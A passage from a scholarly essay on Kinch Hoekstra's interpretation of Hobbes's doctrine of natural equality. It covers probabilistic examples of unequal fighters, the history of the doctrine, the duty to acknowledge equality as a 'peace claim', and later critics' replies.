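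Hobbes next infers equal hope from equal ability, but Hoekstra denies that either requires the other. A strong swimmer may be too nervous to enter a race that a weak swimmer expects to win. Hobbes says in the *Elements* that vain men hope for superiority "not only when they are equal in power, but also when they are inferior". On Hoekstra's interpretation, people fight because each presumes, rightly or wrongly, that he has as good a claim as anyone else, though the stronger will still win most of the fights.

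If so, the outbreak of war is not evidence that the people fighting are equal. Hoekstra allows that the presumption has limits, since a large enough inequality may discourage people from hoping. A man who has watched his neighbour kill ten challengers may give up on taking the neighbour's orchard, however highly he thinks of himself.

### Alpha and Gamma

Hoekstra thinks the best argument for equality is that people can easily kill one another. As he reconstructs it from the *Elements*, nobody's superiority is irresistible, the strong remain vulnerable to the weak, and a person with the advantage cannot be sure of it before the fight. But these points show only that anyone can kill anyone else, not that everyone is equally likely to succeed.

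Hoekstra illustrates the gap with two people, Alpha and Gamma. In a fight, Alpha has a 60% chance of killing Gamma, and Gamma has a 40% chance of killing Alpha. He picks close odds because Hobbes says there is little difference between adults. Even so, their prospects soon diverge if all fights are to the death, Alpha meets only people like Gamma, and Gamma meets only people like Alpha.

| Number of fights | Chance that Alpha is still alive | Chance that Gamma is still alive |
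|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 6% |
| 5 | 8% | 1% |

Alpha is one and a half times as likely as Gamma to survive one fight, but more than seven times as likely to survive five. If the two have some idea of the odds, Alpha will walk up to the orchard and Gamma will back away from it. If they have no idea, they may behave the same way, but Gamma will still die sooner on average.

The table also shows that Alpha's advantage does not make him safe, since he is almost certainly dead after five fights. So the figures support both the conclusion that Alpha and Gamma are unequal and the conclusion that neither can live for long by fighting.

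Hoekstra argues that people in the state of nature can learn who is stronger, even if strangers usually meet only once, because Hobbes lets them acquire reputations and change how they treat one another. He adds that a person can also learn about a stranger's abilities by watching him fight someone else. This is consistent with Hoekstra's earlier argument, in 2007, that people in the state of nature can't easily learn to cooperate because the first mistake may be fatal. It takes much less to find out who is dangerous, which a bystander can do from hiding, than to find out who is trustworthy.

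### If death is infinitely bad

Hobbes calls death the greatest of natural evils. Hoekstra considers the possibility that Hobbes thought it infinitely bad, which could make Alpha and Gamma equal even if their chances are very different.

People usually measure a risk by multiplying the size of a loss by its probability. Suppose Alpha has a one in ten chance of dying in a fight, and Gamma has a nine in ten chance. If death is a loss of 100, Alpha's expected loss is 0.1 × 100, or 10, and Gamma's is 0.9 × 100, or 90. But if death is an infinite loss, both expected losses are infinite. The two risks are then equally unacceptable, and Alpha has as much reason as Gamma to avoid the fight. In that sense the two are equal, at least when deciding what to do.

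Hoekstra objects that this would make people equal under a government as well. A king's footman could poison him, and his chambermaid could stab him in his sleep. By this reasoning each of them is the king's equal, even though he commands an army. Hoekstra thinks Hobbes would accept that conclusion and say that the king is their equal by nature and their superior only by human arrangement.

A worse difficulty is that infinite losses would ruin Hobbes's case for having a government. Even in a peaceful country, everyone has some small chance of dying by violence. If death is infinitely bad, a one-in-a-million chance of it is also an infinite expected loss, so a person would have no reason to prefer peace to war. To avoid this result, Hobbes could add a rule that people should choose whatever gives them the lowest probability of death. They would then prefer peace, but a risk of one in ten would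 also be better than nine in ten, and Alpha and Gamma would be unequal again.

Hoekstra also objects that people don't treat death as infinitely bad, and that Hobbes knew this. Many people will cross a busy road for sweeter fruit on the other side. Suppose crossing adds one chance in ten million of dying, and the sweeter fruit is worth a penny more to someone. If she weighs the risk and still crosses, she is treating her death as a loss of less than ten million pence, or £100,000, which is large but finite. If she treated death as an infinite loss, no fruit would justify the added risk.

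Hobbes's people want a comfortable life as well as a long one, and in chapter 13 they sometimes try to destroy one another for pleasure. Some of them would also rather die than lose face. In the *Elements*, Hobbes says that a man who wants revenge wants his enemy to admit having done wrong, and that many a man would "rather die than do it". He also says there that people don't think life worth having if they must endure scorn. Such people can't regard death as the one loss that outweighs everything else, because they think dishonour is worse.

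Hobbes might answer that they are being foolish, and that he is describing what it would be reasonable to do. This reply may work for the duellist, but it is less convincing for the woman buying fruit, whose behaviour seems sensible. It also would not help Hobbes predict what will happen in the state of nature, where foolish people are as likely to start a fight as reasonable ones.

### Dead within a week

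Alpha's danger grows with time, and this gives him a reason to want peace without any infinite losses. Hoekstra imagines that Alpha has one life-and-death fight every day, each with a one in ten chance of killing him. His chance of surviving seven of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself seven times, or about 48 per cent. His chance of being dead is 1 minus this:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

So Alpha will probably be dead within a week. After thirty days, his chance of being alive is about 4 per cent.

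Gamma's position is still far worse. If he has a 90% chance of dying each day, his chance of lasting a week is one in ten million. On average Alpha will die in his tenth fight, while Gamma will usually die in his first. Both are likely to die soon without peace, so they have the same reason to want it, but this doesn't make them equals.

The calculation also depends on how often people fight. If Alpha had one such fight a year, he would probably be dead within seven years, which is still a good reason to want a government. If he had one every ten years, he would have about two chances in three of surviving for forty years. He might well prefer that risk to a peace in which he had to give up most of what he owned. Hobbes doesn't think war has to involve constant fighting, so he can't assume that Alpha will have a fight every day.

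### Children, science and groups

Hoekstra finds that the argument from killing, even when it works, applies to fewer people than Hobbes's general statements suggest. It doesn't apply to children, whom Hobbes leaves out in his early works by comparing only adults.

Hobbes makes another exception for people who have science, which is strange because he mocks Aristotle for thinking that wise men like himself are naturally superior. The exception can apply in the state of nature, even though Hobbes says there are no arts there, because a civil war can put educated people in that condition, and they would still know geometry. Hoekstra observes that Hobbes would presumably have counted himself as a man of science in a state of nature if he had not fled to Paris.

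Each exception makes the claim of equality easier to defend but less interesting. If Hobbes compares only adults of similar age, health and education, he has already assumed much of the equality he is claiming.

The most important limit is that Hobbes's arguments do not cover groups. Hoekstra points out that they are about a single person "trusting to his own strength", while Hobbes's state of nature is full of people acting together, including whole countries. Countries are not all roughly equal. For example, the small republic of Lucca, which Hobbes mentions in *Leviathan*, could not have destroyed France.

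Hobbes also relies on groups to show that the weakest can kill the strongest, which Hoekstra takes as a sign that the individuals are not equal. Groups can even make an inequality grow. In *Leviathan* Hobbes compares power to fame, which increases as it goes on, and to a heavy body, which moves faster the further it goes. In what Hoekstra calls a reinforcing circle, a reputation for power attracts people who need protection, their help makes the protector more powerful, and his reputation grows again.

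It could change Alpha's prospects a great deal. His chance of survival falls towards zero only if each fight is as dangerous as the last. Suppose instead that each victory wins him enough followers to cut his risk in the next fight by a tenth, from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, then 8.1 per cent, and so on. He would then have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving all his fights, however many there are. If each victory halved his risk, his chance would be about 81 per cent.

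These figures leave out the risk that his followers will turn on him and the threat from other successful leaders, who would be much more dangerous opponents than Gamma. But they show that an early advantage can lead to lasting power, and that the argument from repeated danger applies less strongly to a man who gathers supporters than to one who fights alone.

This is a problem only for the claim that people in the state of nature stay roughly equal until they make a government. It need not weaken Hobbes's political theory, since a man who protects followers in return for obedience is on the way to founding a commonwealth by acquisition, which Hobbes considers as legitimate as one founded by agreement.

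### A preference that unequal people share

Hoekstra concludes that Hobbes's justification of government rests on a preference that people share despite being unequal, rather than on equality. Almost nobody can expect to survive a long series of violent encounters, so almost everybody has reason to prefer living in a commonwealth, if they can get one.

Suppose that Alpha has a 10 per cent chance of dying by violence each year in the state of nature, that Gamma has a 90 per cent chance, and that a government would reduce the risk to 0.1 per cent for each of them. Gamma would gain far more than Alpha, but both would be much safer. Both therefore rank government above the state of nature, and this part of the argument requires only that they agree on that ranking.

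This also explains why equal vulnerability can't be what makes the state of nature so bad. Hoekstra notes that people are, if anything, more equally vulnerable under a government, because each is in only slight danger from fellow subjects, whether strong or weak, and all are in great danger from the sovereign. Hobbes says that subjects shine no more in the sovereign's presence than stars do in the sun's. If equal vulnerability were enough to cause war, a commonwealth would be the most warlike place. People are safer there because the risk from their neighbours is low. Macpherson would deny that governments make people more equally secure, but even unequal protection may be better for everyone than none.

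Gauthier and Kavka could accept most of this, since Hoekstra keeps the fact they had emphasised, that everyone can kill and be killed. He agrees that the argument would fail if some people were so obviously superior that they had nothing to fear from the rest. He differs mainly in that he does not call this mutual vulnerability equality.

Hobbes also can't derive equal terms of entry from the fact that Alpha and Gamma would both be safer under a government. Both prefer some commonwealth to none, but Alpha may hold out for one that favours him, as Ruth could when she was much stronger than Tom.

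The argument still needs a limited equality, meaning the absence of extreme differences between people. Hoekstra also points out that this doesn't give everyone an equal hope of success or explain why people should have a duty to acknowledge one another as equals. Hobbes asserts both the equal hope and the duty, so he must either have made a mistake or had some other reason for calling people equal.

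## Hoekstra's conclusion that the duty to acknowledge equality comes first

Hoekstra argues that Hobbes thought people must acknowledge one another as equals if they are to live in peace, and that Hobbes called them equal in his own books because he was following that rule. In Hoekstra's words, "The imperative grounds the indicative." On the usual reading, which Hoekstra finds in the French scholar Victor Goldschmidt among others, Hobbes believed that people are equal by nature and inferred that they ought to acknowledge it. Some later writers call the equality Hoekstra describes a postulate, but his own terms are "attribute", "acknowledge" and "peace claim".

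### Equal liberty and equal right

According to Hoekstra, Hobbes's most definite statements of equality concern liberty and right. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan*, for example, Hobbes says that all men are equally free by nature. He must mean free from obligation, as a gift is free when no law or promise bound the giver to make it. Nobody in the state of nature is anybody's subject, so, leaving aside the laws of nature, everyone there is equally free in this sense. He can't mean the absence of external obstacles, which is how he defines freedom elsewhere in the book, because someone who lives among mountains and rivers meets more obstacles than someone on a plain.

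Hobbes identifies this liberty with natural right, so natural right is equal too. According to Hoekstra, Hobbes assumes this right from the start rather than deriving it from equal power. Hobbes does say in the *Elements* that the right of self-protection comes from danger and the danger from equal forces, but Hoekstra thinks equality of force only explains why nobody becomes safe enough to stop needing the right. Similarly, a householder has the right to lock his door whether or not there are burglars about, and the burglars only explain why he keeps locking it.

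Hoekstra thinks that Hobbes meant these claims and that they resemble modern ideas of equality more closely than anything Hobbes says about killing. But they don't explain the ninth law of nature. If Tom is nobody's subject, then Ruth has no natural authority over him, but it doesn't follow that she shouldn't call him a fool.

### A doctrine older than Hobbes

Hoekstra argues that others rejected natural hierarchy before Hobbes, though readers have often praised Hobbes for being the first. In Hoekstra's short history, Aristotle is closer to being the exception in supporting it. Aristotle defended natural slavery partly in reply to people who denied that anyone was a slave by nature. The Greek rhetoric teacher Alcidamas said that god had left everyone free and nature had made no one a slave.

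Roman lawyers wrote the doctrine of natural equality into their legal texts but kept slavery. In the extracts printed in *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*, slaves do not count as persons under the civil law, although all men are equal under natural law. The freeing of slaves belongs to the law of nations, because under natural law there was no slavery to end.

The Church Fathers, early Christian writers, held similar views. Ambrose wrote that nature creates everyone equal, and Augustine wrote that no human being originally had dominion over another. Gregory of Nyssa argued that to set oneself above a natural equal is pride. Pope Gregory the Great agreed that people are equal by nature and called pride the beginning of all other sins. So when Hobbes called the breach of his ninth law pride, he was repeating a connection that Christians had made for more than a thousand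 years.

By about 1600, Jesuits, Calvinists and members of the Church of England all taught some form of the doctrine of natural equality, and few of them drew radical conclusions from it. Since they traced subjection to people's own choices or to sin, they could even use natural equality to argue for obedience. Hobbes uses it in much the same way when he derives the sovereign's authority from the consent of free people.

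The civil war made the doctrine that people are born free and equal more dangerous. In 1642 the pamphleteer Henry Parker argued on Parliament's behalf that power belonged originally to the people. Royalists who answered him mostly accepted the doctrine but disputed what followed from it. John Maxwell, for example, said that people are born free from slavery but not from government. The Levellers Richard Overton and John Lilburne then used the doctrine to attack existing privileges. In the army debates at Putney in October 1647, Henry Ireton objected that equal natural right would give everyone a right to everything. Hobbes had drawn the same conclusion in 1640 and used it to show why people need a sovereign.

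Hoekstra suggests that the radicals' demands may have influenced Hobbes even more than the traditional doctrine did. The dates limit this suggestion, because the Leveller pamphlets he cites are from 1646 and 1647, and Hobbes had already written in 1640 that men "ought to admit" equality. Hoekstra also has evidence that Hobbes connected slights with civil conflict long before the Levellers. In the preface to his 1629 translation of Thucydides, Hobbes called aristocracy "the authority of the Few" and agreed with Thucydides that members of such a government who feel undervalued bear it less patiently than people in a democracy, and that sedition follows. However, the people taking offence in that passage were grandees.

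### From contempt to a duty

Hoekstra's argument begins with how people react to contempt. In the *Elements*, Hobbes says that every man thinks well of himself and hates "to see the same in others". They provoke one another with words and other signs of contempt, and finally fight to settle who is better. In *De Cive* he says that most men would rather lose their lives than suffer reproach, so he forbids people to show scorn, even by laughing. He says the powerful break this law when they jeer at the weak, as judges do when they mock the guilty. A prisoner can hardly retaliate on the spot, so Hobbes evidently didn't limit the rule to cases of immediate danger, though the prisoner may have friends in court and may be free again one day.

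Contempt has this effect whether or not it is deserved. If Ruth and Tom are equal but Ruth believes she is superior, she may treat him in a way that starts a fight. If she really is superior but Tom believes he is her equal, the same treatment may also start one. In both cases the quarrel comes from what they believe about their rank and how they show it. Better information would not bring everyone to agree, because people's opinions of themselves conflict. If everyone in a town believes they are wiser than all the others, at most one of them can be right.

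Hoekstra thinks Hobbes tries to cure pride by convincing people that they are equal. On this account, the arguments in chapter 13 are partly meant to make people, especially the nobility, doubt that their superiority is natural. But Hobbes didn't expect to convince everybody. He complains in *Leviathan* that men lack the "humility, and patience" to let the rough edges of their present greatness be taken off. He explains that he took the book's title from the Book of Job, where God calls the monster Leviathan king of the proud.

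So the rule that brings peace must be one a proud man can follow while he is still proud. It cannot depend on his changing his mind about his merits, or on his being wrong about them. He must treat others as equals because they will not live in peace with him otherwise.

### Why a later chapter might explain an earlier one

Hoekstra explains chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by a law that Hobbes does not state until chapter 15. He defends this by arguing that the laws of nature already apply in the state of nature, so Hobbes can be obeying one before he has introduced it. He also cites the preface to *De Cive*, where Hobbes says that political events led him to present his arguments out of order. This second point is weaker than it seems, because Hobbes was explaining why he had published the third part of his philosophy before the first two, and a writer may do that and still put the chapters of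 each book in logical order.

The *Elements* provides better evidence, because Hobbes puts the advice to admit equality near the beginning of its chapter on the state of nature, before he states any law of nature. Hoekstra concludes that the duty to acknowledge equality follows from vulnerability without the intermediate claim that people are equal. The order gives this reading some support, but Hobbes's summary of the paragraph containing the advice states equality as a fact.

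Hoekstra sets out his rule of interpretation in a footnote. If an author makes a claim and also argues that everyone has a moral, prudential and religious duty to make it whether or not it is true, readers should reconsider what the author was doing when he made it. They have more reason to do so if he clearly cared about the duty and his arguments for the claim are doubtful.

The rule is sensible, but it proves less than it may seem to. Suppose a ship's captain orders his crew to tell the passengers that the ship is safe, whether or not it is, and then tells them so himself. A passenger who knows about the order learns nothing about what he believes, because he would have said the same thing either way. If she thought there was an even chance that he believed the ship was safe, she should still think so, rather than conclude that he believes it is unsafe.

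Because the ninth law requires people to acknowledge each other as equals, Hobbes's statements of equality are poor evidence that he believed in it, but they aren't evidence that he didn't. To show that he didn't, Hoekstra has to rely on the passages in which Hobbes describes people's unequal strength, experience, reason and passions. Hobbes also gave reasons for equality, which readers can check regardless of what the law requires people to acknowledge.

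### Acknowledging and knowing

The wording of the ninth law supports Hoekstra, because people can acknowledge something without discovering it. He notes that the Latin verb *cognoscere* means to perceive that something is the case. *Agnoscere*, which Hobbes uses in *De Cive* for the acknowledgement of equality, can also mean to declare something, allow it or accept it as one's own. In Roman law, *agnoscere filium* could mean recognising a natural son or adopting another boy. A man who adopted was not mistaken about the boy's birth, and by taking on a father's duties he made the boy legally his son.

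Christian writers also contrasted knowledge with acknowledgement. Augustine thought that knowledge of God could not save anyone without acknowledgement, which involves the will and overcomes pride. Erasmus gave the example of an ungrateful man who knows that someone has done him a kindness but pretends that he owes nothing in return. These writers usually had in mind people who already knew the truth and refused to honour it. Hoekstra needs the opposite case, in which a person acknowledges something he doesn't know to be true. The adopted son is a better example of that.

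This reading also fits the passage in *De Cive* where Hobbes equates acknowledging equality with attributing it. Hoekstra notes that the Latin verb for "attribute" can mean either to ascribe a quality to someone or to grant him something. A chairman who gives every member one vote grants them equal influence over the decision, even if some are much more persuasive than others. If "acknowledge" means "grant" in this sense, it has the same meaning in both cases of Hobbes's argument, as the argument requires.

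### What kind of statement Hobbes was making

People can treat each other as equals without saying anything false, but Hobbes also wrote that they *are* equal. Hoekstra considers several explanations for why Hobbes might have written this if he thought it was false.

Hobbes's claim that people are equal might have been a noble lie, Plato's term for a myth that citizens are taught for their own good. Hobbes thought that people may have a duty to say false things, or to keep quiet about true ones, when the law of nature or the civil law requires it. Hoekstra doesn't rule this explanation out, but he thinks readers should consider others first. Such a lie would also have been careless, since Hobbes tells his readers that they must admit equality even if nature has made them unequal.

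Or Hobbes may have wanted his readers to persuade themselves that people are equal. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God because they would gain far more if he exists than they would lose if he doesn't. Someone could similarly argue that people should try to believe in equality because peace may depend on it. But Pascal's advice works only if people can bring themselves to believe something because it is useful, and Hobbes says in *Leviathan* that belief and unbelief "never follow men's commands", which presumably include the commands people give themselves.

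Hobbes might instead have meant that people are, for the most part, roughly equal. He often generalises in this way. For example, he says that people try to preserve themselves, although he knows that some throw their lives away. He says so because prudent people and good lawmakers will usually do well to assume it. This reading makes Hobbes neither a liar nor a fool, but Hoekstra objects that some of his statements are much stronger, and that a generalisation gives no guidance to someone who has good reason to think he has met an exception.

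A presumption can still guide such a person. What people are willing to take for granted depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong. Hoekstra's example is a reader who believes she will not suddenly lose her balance, but who may become less sure at the edge of a cliff. He cites the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who argued that people can reasonably adopt a presumption for its moral or social effects, even without enough evidence to prove it. People who handle guns, for instance, treat every gun as loaded, even those they believe are empty.

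Suppose Ruth loses 1 by treating Tom as an equal, whatever he is like. If she slights him, she loses 50 if he is able to take revenge and nothing if he isn't. If *q* is the probability that he is able to, she loses 50*q* on average by slighting him, so she should treat him as an equal whenever *q* is more than 1/50, or 2 per cent. She may be 95 per cent sure that he is harmless and still have good reason to act as if he were not. The presumption would lapse only if she became more than 98 per cent sure.

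Hoekstra's most developed explanation is that a statement of equality can work like a courtesy. Saying "It was nice to meet you" is usually polite even if the listener has no idea whether it is true, though it would fail if the speaker rolled his eyes. Hobbes himself thought that some sentences only look like descriptions. He said that when people call God omniscient they are offering praise, because they cannot know God's nature. Hoekstra suggests that "you are my equal" may likewise be a "peace claim" rather than a truth claim, meaning that people say it to live together peacefully.

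Hoekstra tests the idea with an awkward question. Suppose Tom notices how politely Ruth treats him and asks whether she really thinks he is her natural equal. If she says no, she is only trying to keep him quiet, her politeness has been wasted. Hobbes would require her to say yes even if she doesn't believe it, since he recognises a duty to seek peace but no general duty to tell the truth. Tom need not be deceived, since he may care less about whether Ruth believes he is her equal than about whether she is willing to say so.

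The claim about peace fits a wider view that Hoekstra had already defended in *The end of philosophy (the case of Hobbes)* (2006). He argued there that Hobbes valued philosophy above all for its benefit to human beings, rather than for truth, and that this limited what Hobbes was willing to say as a philosopher. The comparison with courtesy also suits the manners of the time. Bejan, in *Hobbes and Hats*, points out that small gestures can convey large ideas, including how to acknowledge equality, and examines what it meant for men to take off their hats or keep them on.

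But the comparison works better for what Ruth says to Tom than for what Hobbes says to his readers. Hobbes supports natural equality with arguments about poison, allies and experience, whereas nobody offers evidence for "nice to meet you". Courtesy may explain why he asserted equality, but not why he tried to prove it. Hoekstra can answer that the arguments were meant to humble proud readers, in which case chapter 13 combines a peace claim with an attempt at persuasion. In *Hobbes on Equality and Recognition*, Frilli (2025) rejects the reduction of equality to a peace claim altogether.

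### More than good manners

Hoekstra stresses that Hobbes asks for equal benefits as well as polite words. In *De Cive* Hobbes even says that equity contains all the other laws of nature.

The duty concerns people's conduct more than their character. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes distinguishes a just man, who takes care that all his actions are just, from a just action, which even an unjust man may perform out of fear. Hoekstra points out that acknowledging others as equals requires justice of actions, not of persons. A duke who privately despises his neighbours can therefore fulfil the duty, as long as he claims no more than they do and never shows his contempt.

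Hobbes thinks peace requires people to acknowledge one another as equals, but it also requires a large inequality of power between the sovereign and everyone else. People who found a commonwealth by agreement have to create that inequality, and they can agree to do so only if nobody demands special privileges at the start for being naturally superior. In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes says that people too proud to accept equal conditions cannot form a society. In a commonwealth founded by conquest, an existing inequality helps to end the war, but Hoekstra thinks the parties must still acknowledge one another as natural equals.

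Hobbes could therefore use the doctrine against both the nobility and the radicals. He could tell the nobility that their only right to their rank came from the sovereign, and that their talents would earn more recognition under a government than in a war. He could tell the radicals that natural equality was a dangerous condition to escape, not a model for society.

Hoekstra suggests, without arguing the point at length, that this approach may still be useful. People may be incapable of a society in which everyone sincerely believes that everyone else has equal worth. They may find it easier to agree that they have to treat one another as equals, because they need one another's cooperation and none of them will accept less.

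### The facts the argument still needs

Hoekstra concedes that Hobbes's argument for a commonwealth still depends on a fact about power, the absence of natural inequalities that are "overwhelming, widespread, and manifest". An inequality must have all three features to defeat the argument. Hoekstra doesn't define the three words, but the rest of his chapter indicates what each excludes.

An ordinary advantage is not "overwhelming." Alpha had better odds against Gamma, for example, but still needed peace. An adult's power over a newborn baby is overwhelming, because the baby can do nothing to the adult. Everyone must be in real danger of being killed by others, but people don't have to be equally vulnerable.

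"Widespread" excludes rare exceptions. A few people are too ill to hurt anyone, and a few have scientific knowledge that their neighbours lack, but most people still have reason to want a government. The word is less clear when the exception is someone far stronger than everyone else. In a group of 1,000 people who are roughly equal except for one unbeatable giant, only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include the giant. This means 0.2 per cent of the pairs are grossly unequal, yet everyone else is at the giant's mercy. Hobbes said that a single man of irresistible power would have kept his right to rule everybody, so an inequality should count as widespread if it affects most people, even if only one person benefits.

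"Manifest" excludes inequalities that nobody can recognise before a fight. If Alpha could defeat everyone he will ever meet but can't know it, he has as much reason as anyone else to fear the next stranger. Hobbes says in the *Elements* that most men provoke others "upon no assurance of odds", without being sure they have the advantage. It also matters who can see the inequality. If only Ruth knows that Tom can't hurt her, she loses her reason to offer him equal terms, but he may still attack her. If Tom knows it too, he may submit without a fight.

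The inequality must also be natural, so a king's power over his footman does not count.

Hoekstra states this condition before he turns to the duty to acknowledge equality, when he explains why everyone would prefer a commonwealth to the state of nature. But the duty also depends on it. Hoekstra says that people need one another's agreement only if each could be killed by others, and without that need the ninth law gives a superior person no reason to offer equal terms.

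## Replies and rival accounts since 2013

Readers who think Hobbes meant equality as a fact can quote him against Hoekstra. In chapter 15 of the English *Leviathan*, just before the ninth law of nature, Hobbes says that people in the state of nature have no use for asking which of them is superior, since "all men are equal" there, and he adds that he has already shown this. He must mean chapter 13, and he goes on to appeal to experience against Aristotle, as a writer would if he thought he had established a fact. The locked doors and chests of chapter 13 are less useful to these readers, because they show only that people distrust one another, which they might do even if unequal.

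Eleanor Curran argues in *Hobbes on Equality* that Hobbes believed in equality. He also had practical reasons for asserting it, but they don't rule out that he believed it.

In the Lloyd volume, Hoekstra answers by pointing to the Latin edition, where Hobbes cut this sentence, among others. The cut is some evidence that Hobbes no longer wanted to claim he had proved equality. However, Farnesi (2022) counts five occurrences of the term for equality in *Leviathan* and finds all five in the Latin as well. Both findings can be right if Farnesi counted only the noun, since the sentences Hobbes cut use the adjective "equal".

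The Latin text contains better evidence for Hoekstra than these cuts. As Marques noticed, its ninth law is simply that people are by nature equal to one another. That statement would be odd in a list of rules for keeping the peace if it only reported a fact, but it makes sense if Hobbes used such sentences to tell people how to treat one another.

### An equality of weakness

Yoshimi Izukura also reads natural equality as a norm, but thinks people come to accept it by imagining a war. *Hobbes on Human Equality*, a revised version of Izukura's November 2018 talk at the University of Tokyo, starts from several apparent contradictions. Hobbes says people fight because they know they are equal, but also because vain people refuse to admit it. He says they fight because they want the same things, but also because they can't agree on what is good.

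Izukura argues that Hobbes conflated two arguments. In the first, Hobbes takes ordinary society apart until he reaches a war of all against all. In the second, he starts from that war and works out the rules that would end it. People discover their equality at the end of the first argument, and Hobbes then uses it as a premise of the second. By putting equality at the start of chapter 13, he made it look like an observation about bodies and minds.

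On this view, people discover that they are equally weak. Measurement could not establish this, because nobody has fixed in advance how large a difference must be to count. They come to accept it by imagining a condition in which anyone might kill them and nobody will help.

Izukura uses chapter 10 of *Leviathan* to explain why people don't notice this weakness in ordinary life. Most of what Hobbes calls power, such as riches, reputation, eloquence and friends, is a way of getting other people to help. A banker can hire guards and a famous general can raise an army, but neither can do much if everyone stops cooperating. So people who seem far above their neighbours in society might be close to their level in a war of all against all. This is a better argument for natural equality than Hobbes's joke that everyone is content with his own wisdom.

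The argument works only if people in that war are alone. If the weak can find allies, so can the general, as Tyrrell would have pointed out. Someone who kept winning might also refuse to admit that he was as weak as everybody else. Izukura's claim that everyone in such a war would accept equality is partly a prediction about how people would react, and it could be wrong.

A defender of the factual reading could add that Izukura has replaced one fact with another, since the norm depends on people dying easily and needing one another's help. Izukura seems to accept this, and concludes that Hobbes's scheme would secure peace "as long as human conditions do not change radically".

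Izukura also thinks that if people's equal rights come from their need for one another, they must help one another when they can, not just leave one another alone. Hobbes supports this in his fifth law of nature, where he says that a man who keeps things he does not need from people who need them is guilty of the war that follows.

### Peace or equal worth

People who accept equality to escape a war value it for what it does. Brooke, in *Non-Intrinsic Egalitarianism, from Hobbes to Rousseau*, thinks Hobbes valued it only in this way. He borrows the philosopher Martin O'Neill's distinction between "strong" and "weak" egalitarians. Strong egalitarians object to inequality because it leads to stigma, servility and domination, which prevent people from living together as equals. Weak egalitarians want less inequality for reasons that are not specifically about equality, such as preventing riots.

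Brooke thinks Hobbes is at most a weak egalitarian, because all the laws of nature serve civil peace. Hobbes may not even be that, since inequality might help to keep the peace. On the usual view of his commonwealth, proud people stop killing one another and compete for bigger houses and faster cars instead, which gives their pride a harmless outlet. István Hont saw more concern with inequality in *Leviathan*, where the state regulates trade and luxury and supports people who can't support themselves. Richard Tuck went further and argued that the competitive passions themselves fade once the sovereign has made people safe and settled who comes first. But Brooke says that even in Tuck's version, equality is a consequence of preventing violence.

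Suppose a town could keep the peace equally well whether everyone greeted everyone else in the same way or cobblers bowed to drapers and didn't mind. A strong egalitarian would still have a reason to prefer the shared greeting, but if Brooke is right, Hobbes would not.

Frilli thinks Hobbes's equality is more than useful. He connects people's claim to rule themselves with their equal worth as persons, and believes that both the moral law and the making of covenants depend on people recognising this in one another.

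Covenants offer the most promising support for him. To make a covenant with Tom, Ruth must treat him as someone who can bind himself and whose consent matters. Hobbes says that nobody can make a covenant with an animal, because it cannot understand or accept a transfer of right. So people who make peace by covenant must already recognise one another as able to give binding consent, and that recognition cannot be merely one of the terms they agree on.

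Hoekstra could agree with this but deny that they are recognising equality. A victor who spares a captive in return for a promise of obedience also treats him as able to bind himself, yet becomes his master. The victor recognises that the captive can make a promise, which is much less than recognising him as an equal.

Hobbes's account of worth is another obstacle for Frilli. In chapter 10 of *Leviathan* he says that a man's worth is his price, or what others would give for the use of his power, and some people command a much higher price than others. Izukura contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's view that persons have equal dignity because they have no price. Hobbes accepts that people's prices differ but still requires them to acknowledge one another as equals.

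Frilli's supporters can reply that people who refuse unequal terms may be defending a claim to govern themselves that others ought to respect. But Hobbes's argument for the ninth law works equally well if that claim is unjustified, as long as people will fight for it.

Frilli admits that his reading fits badly with absolute sovereignty. A subject who believes in his own equal worth may expect the sovereign to respect it, and may resist when the sovereign does not. According to *Anthropology and Recognition in Hobbes's Leviathan*, Hobbes's theory of representation makes recognition possible but also neutralises its political implications. This is plausible, since subjects who have authorised everything the sovereign does can hardly complain that he has slighted them. Hoekstra has less difficulty with absolute sovereignty, because if the duty to acknowledge equality exists for the sake of peace,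 it can't require anyone to start a rebellion over it.

### Contempt, hats and good manners

Teresa Bejan attributes to Hobbes a deeper concern with equal standing than Brooke does, but not a belief in equal worth. Bejan (2022), in *Hobbes against hate speech*, connects the ninth law with the eighth, which forbids showing hatred or contempt. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron had defended laws against hate speech, arguing that it damages people's standing as equals. He thought Hobbes was no help to this argument because he read Hobbes as caring only about the fights that insults provoke. Bejan replies that Hobbes also saw that an insult can itself lower a person's standing, much as a referee sends a player off by showing a red card.

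Bejan bases this partly on Hobbes's distinction between hatred and contempt. Someone who hates an enemy admits that the enemy matters, while someone who feels contempt treats him as too weak to notice. A reputation for power is itself a kind of power, so a person who loses the reputation also loses some power. Her main example is Charles I, whose opponents called him a tyrant until some of his subjects thought it lawful to kill him.

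Signs of respect also help to establish rank. Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to decide what signs of respect subjects must show one another "in public or private meetings". Such signs were in dispute when he published *Leviathan*. The Levellers had been refusing to take off their hats to their superiors, and the Quakers later did the same. Bejan points out that the men in the crowd on the book's title page wear hats in their sovereign's presence. Hobbes's former friend the Earl of Clarendon accused him of flattering the people with the word "equality", which Clarendon said "signifies nothing but keeping on their hats".

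Bejan argues that people become equals partly by behaving as equals. She quotes Hoekstra's remark that Hobbes wanted people to create a state of affairs by acknowledging it, and extends this from what people profess to how they talk, gesture and greet one another. This is plausible for social standing, which consists largely in how others treat someone. But it can't be true of strength, because being treated as an equal doesn't make someone able to harm a person he couldn't harm before.

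Hobbes may also have thought insults less powerful than Bejan suggests. In chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, he observes that ancient and modern states had not punished insults that cause only grief, because they supposed that an insult does not hurt people who are conscious of their own virtue. If they were right, the victim's character partly determines how much damage an insult does.

Manners may also explain why equality should satisfy people who want to be superior. If Tom and Ruth each think they are better than the other, both may feel insulted at being treated as equals, so it isn't obvious why they would stop fighting. In *The Natural Laws of Good Manners* (2018), Clifton Mark looks for the answer in early modern ideas of civility.

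Bejan describes two virtues that suggest how manners could help. Discretion is knowing what to say in front of whom. Complaisance is making oneself agreeable, and Hobbes made it his fifth law of nature. If Ruth and Tom both practise these virtues, each can go on privately believing that he or she is the better person, and they can avoid a public ranking, which could not please them both.

Equal treatment may also be the best that each can get from the other without a fight. Suppose that each would most like to be treated as a superior, would accept being treated as an equal, and would fight rather than be treated as an inferior. If Ruth is treated as Tom's superior, then Tom is treated as her inferior and will fight, and the same is true in reverse. Equal treatment is therefore the only arrangement that both will accept.

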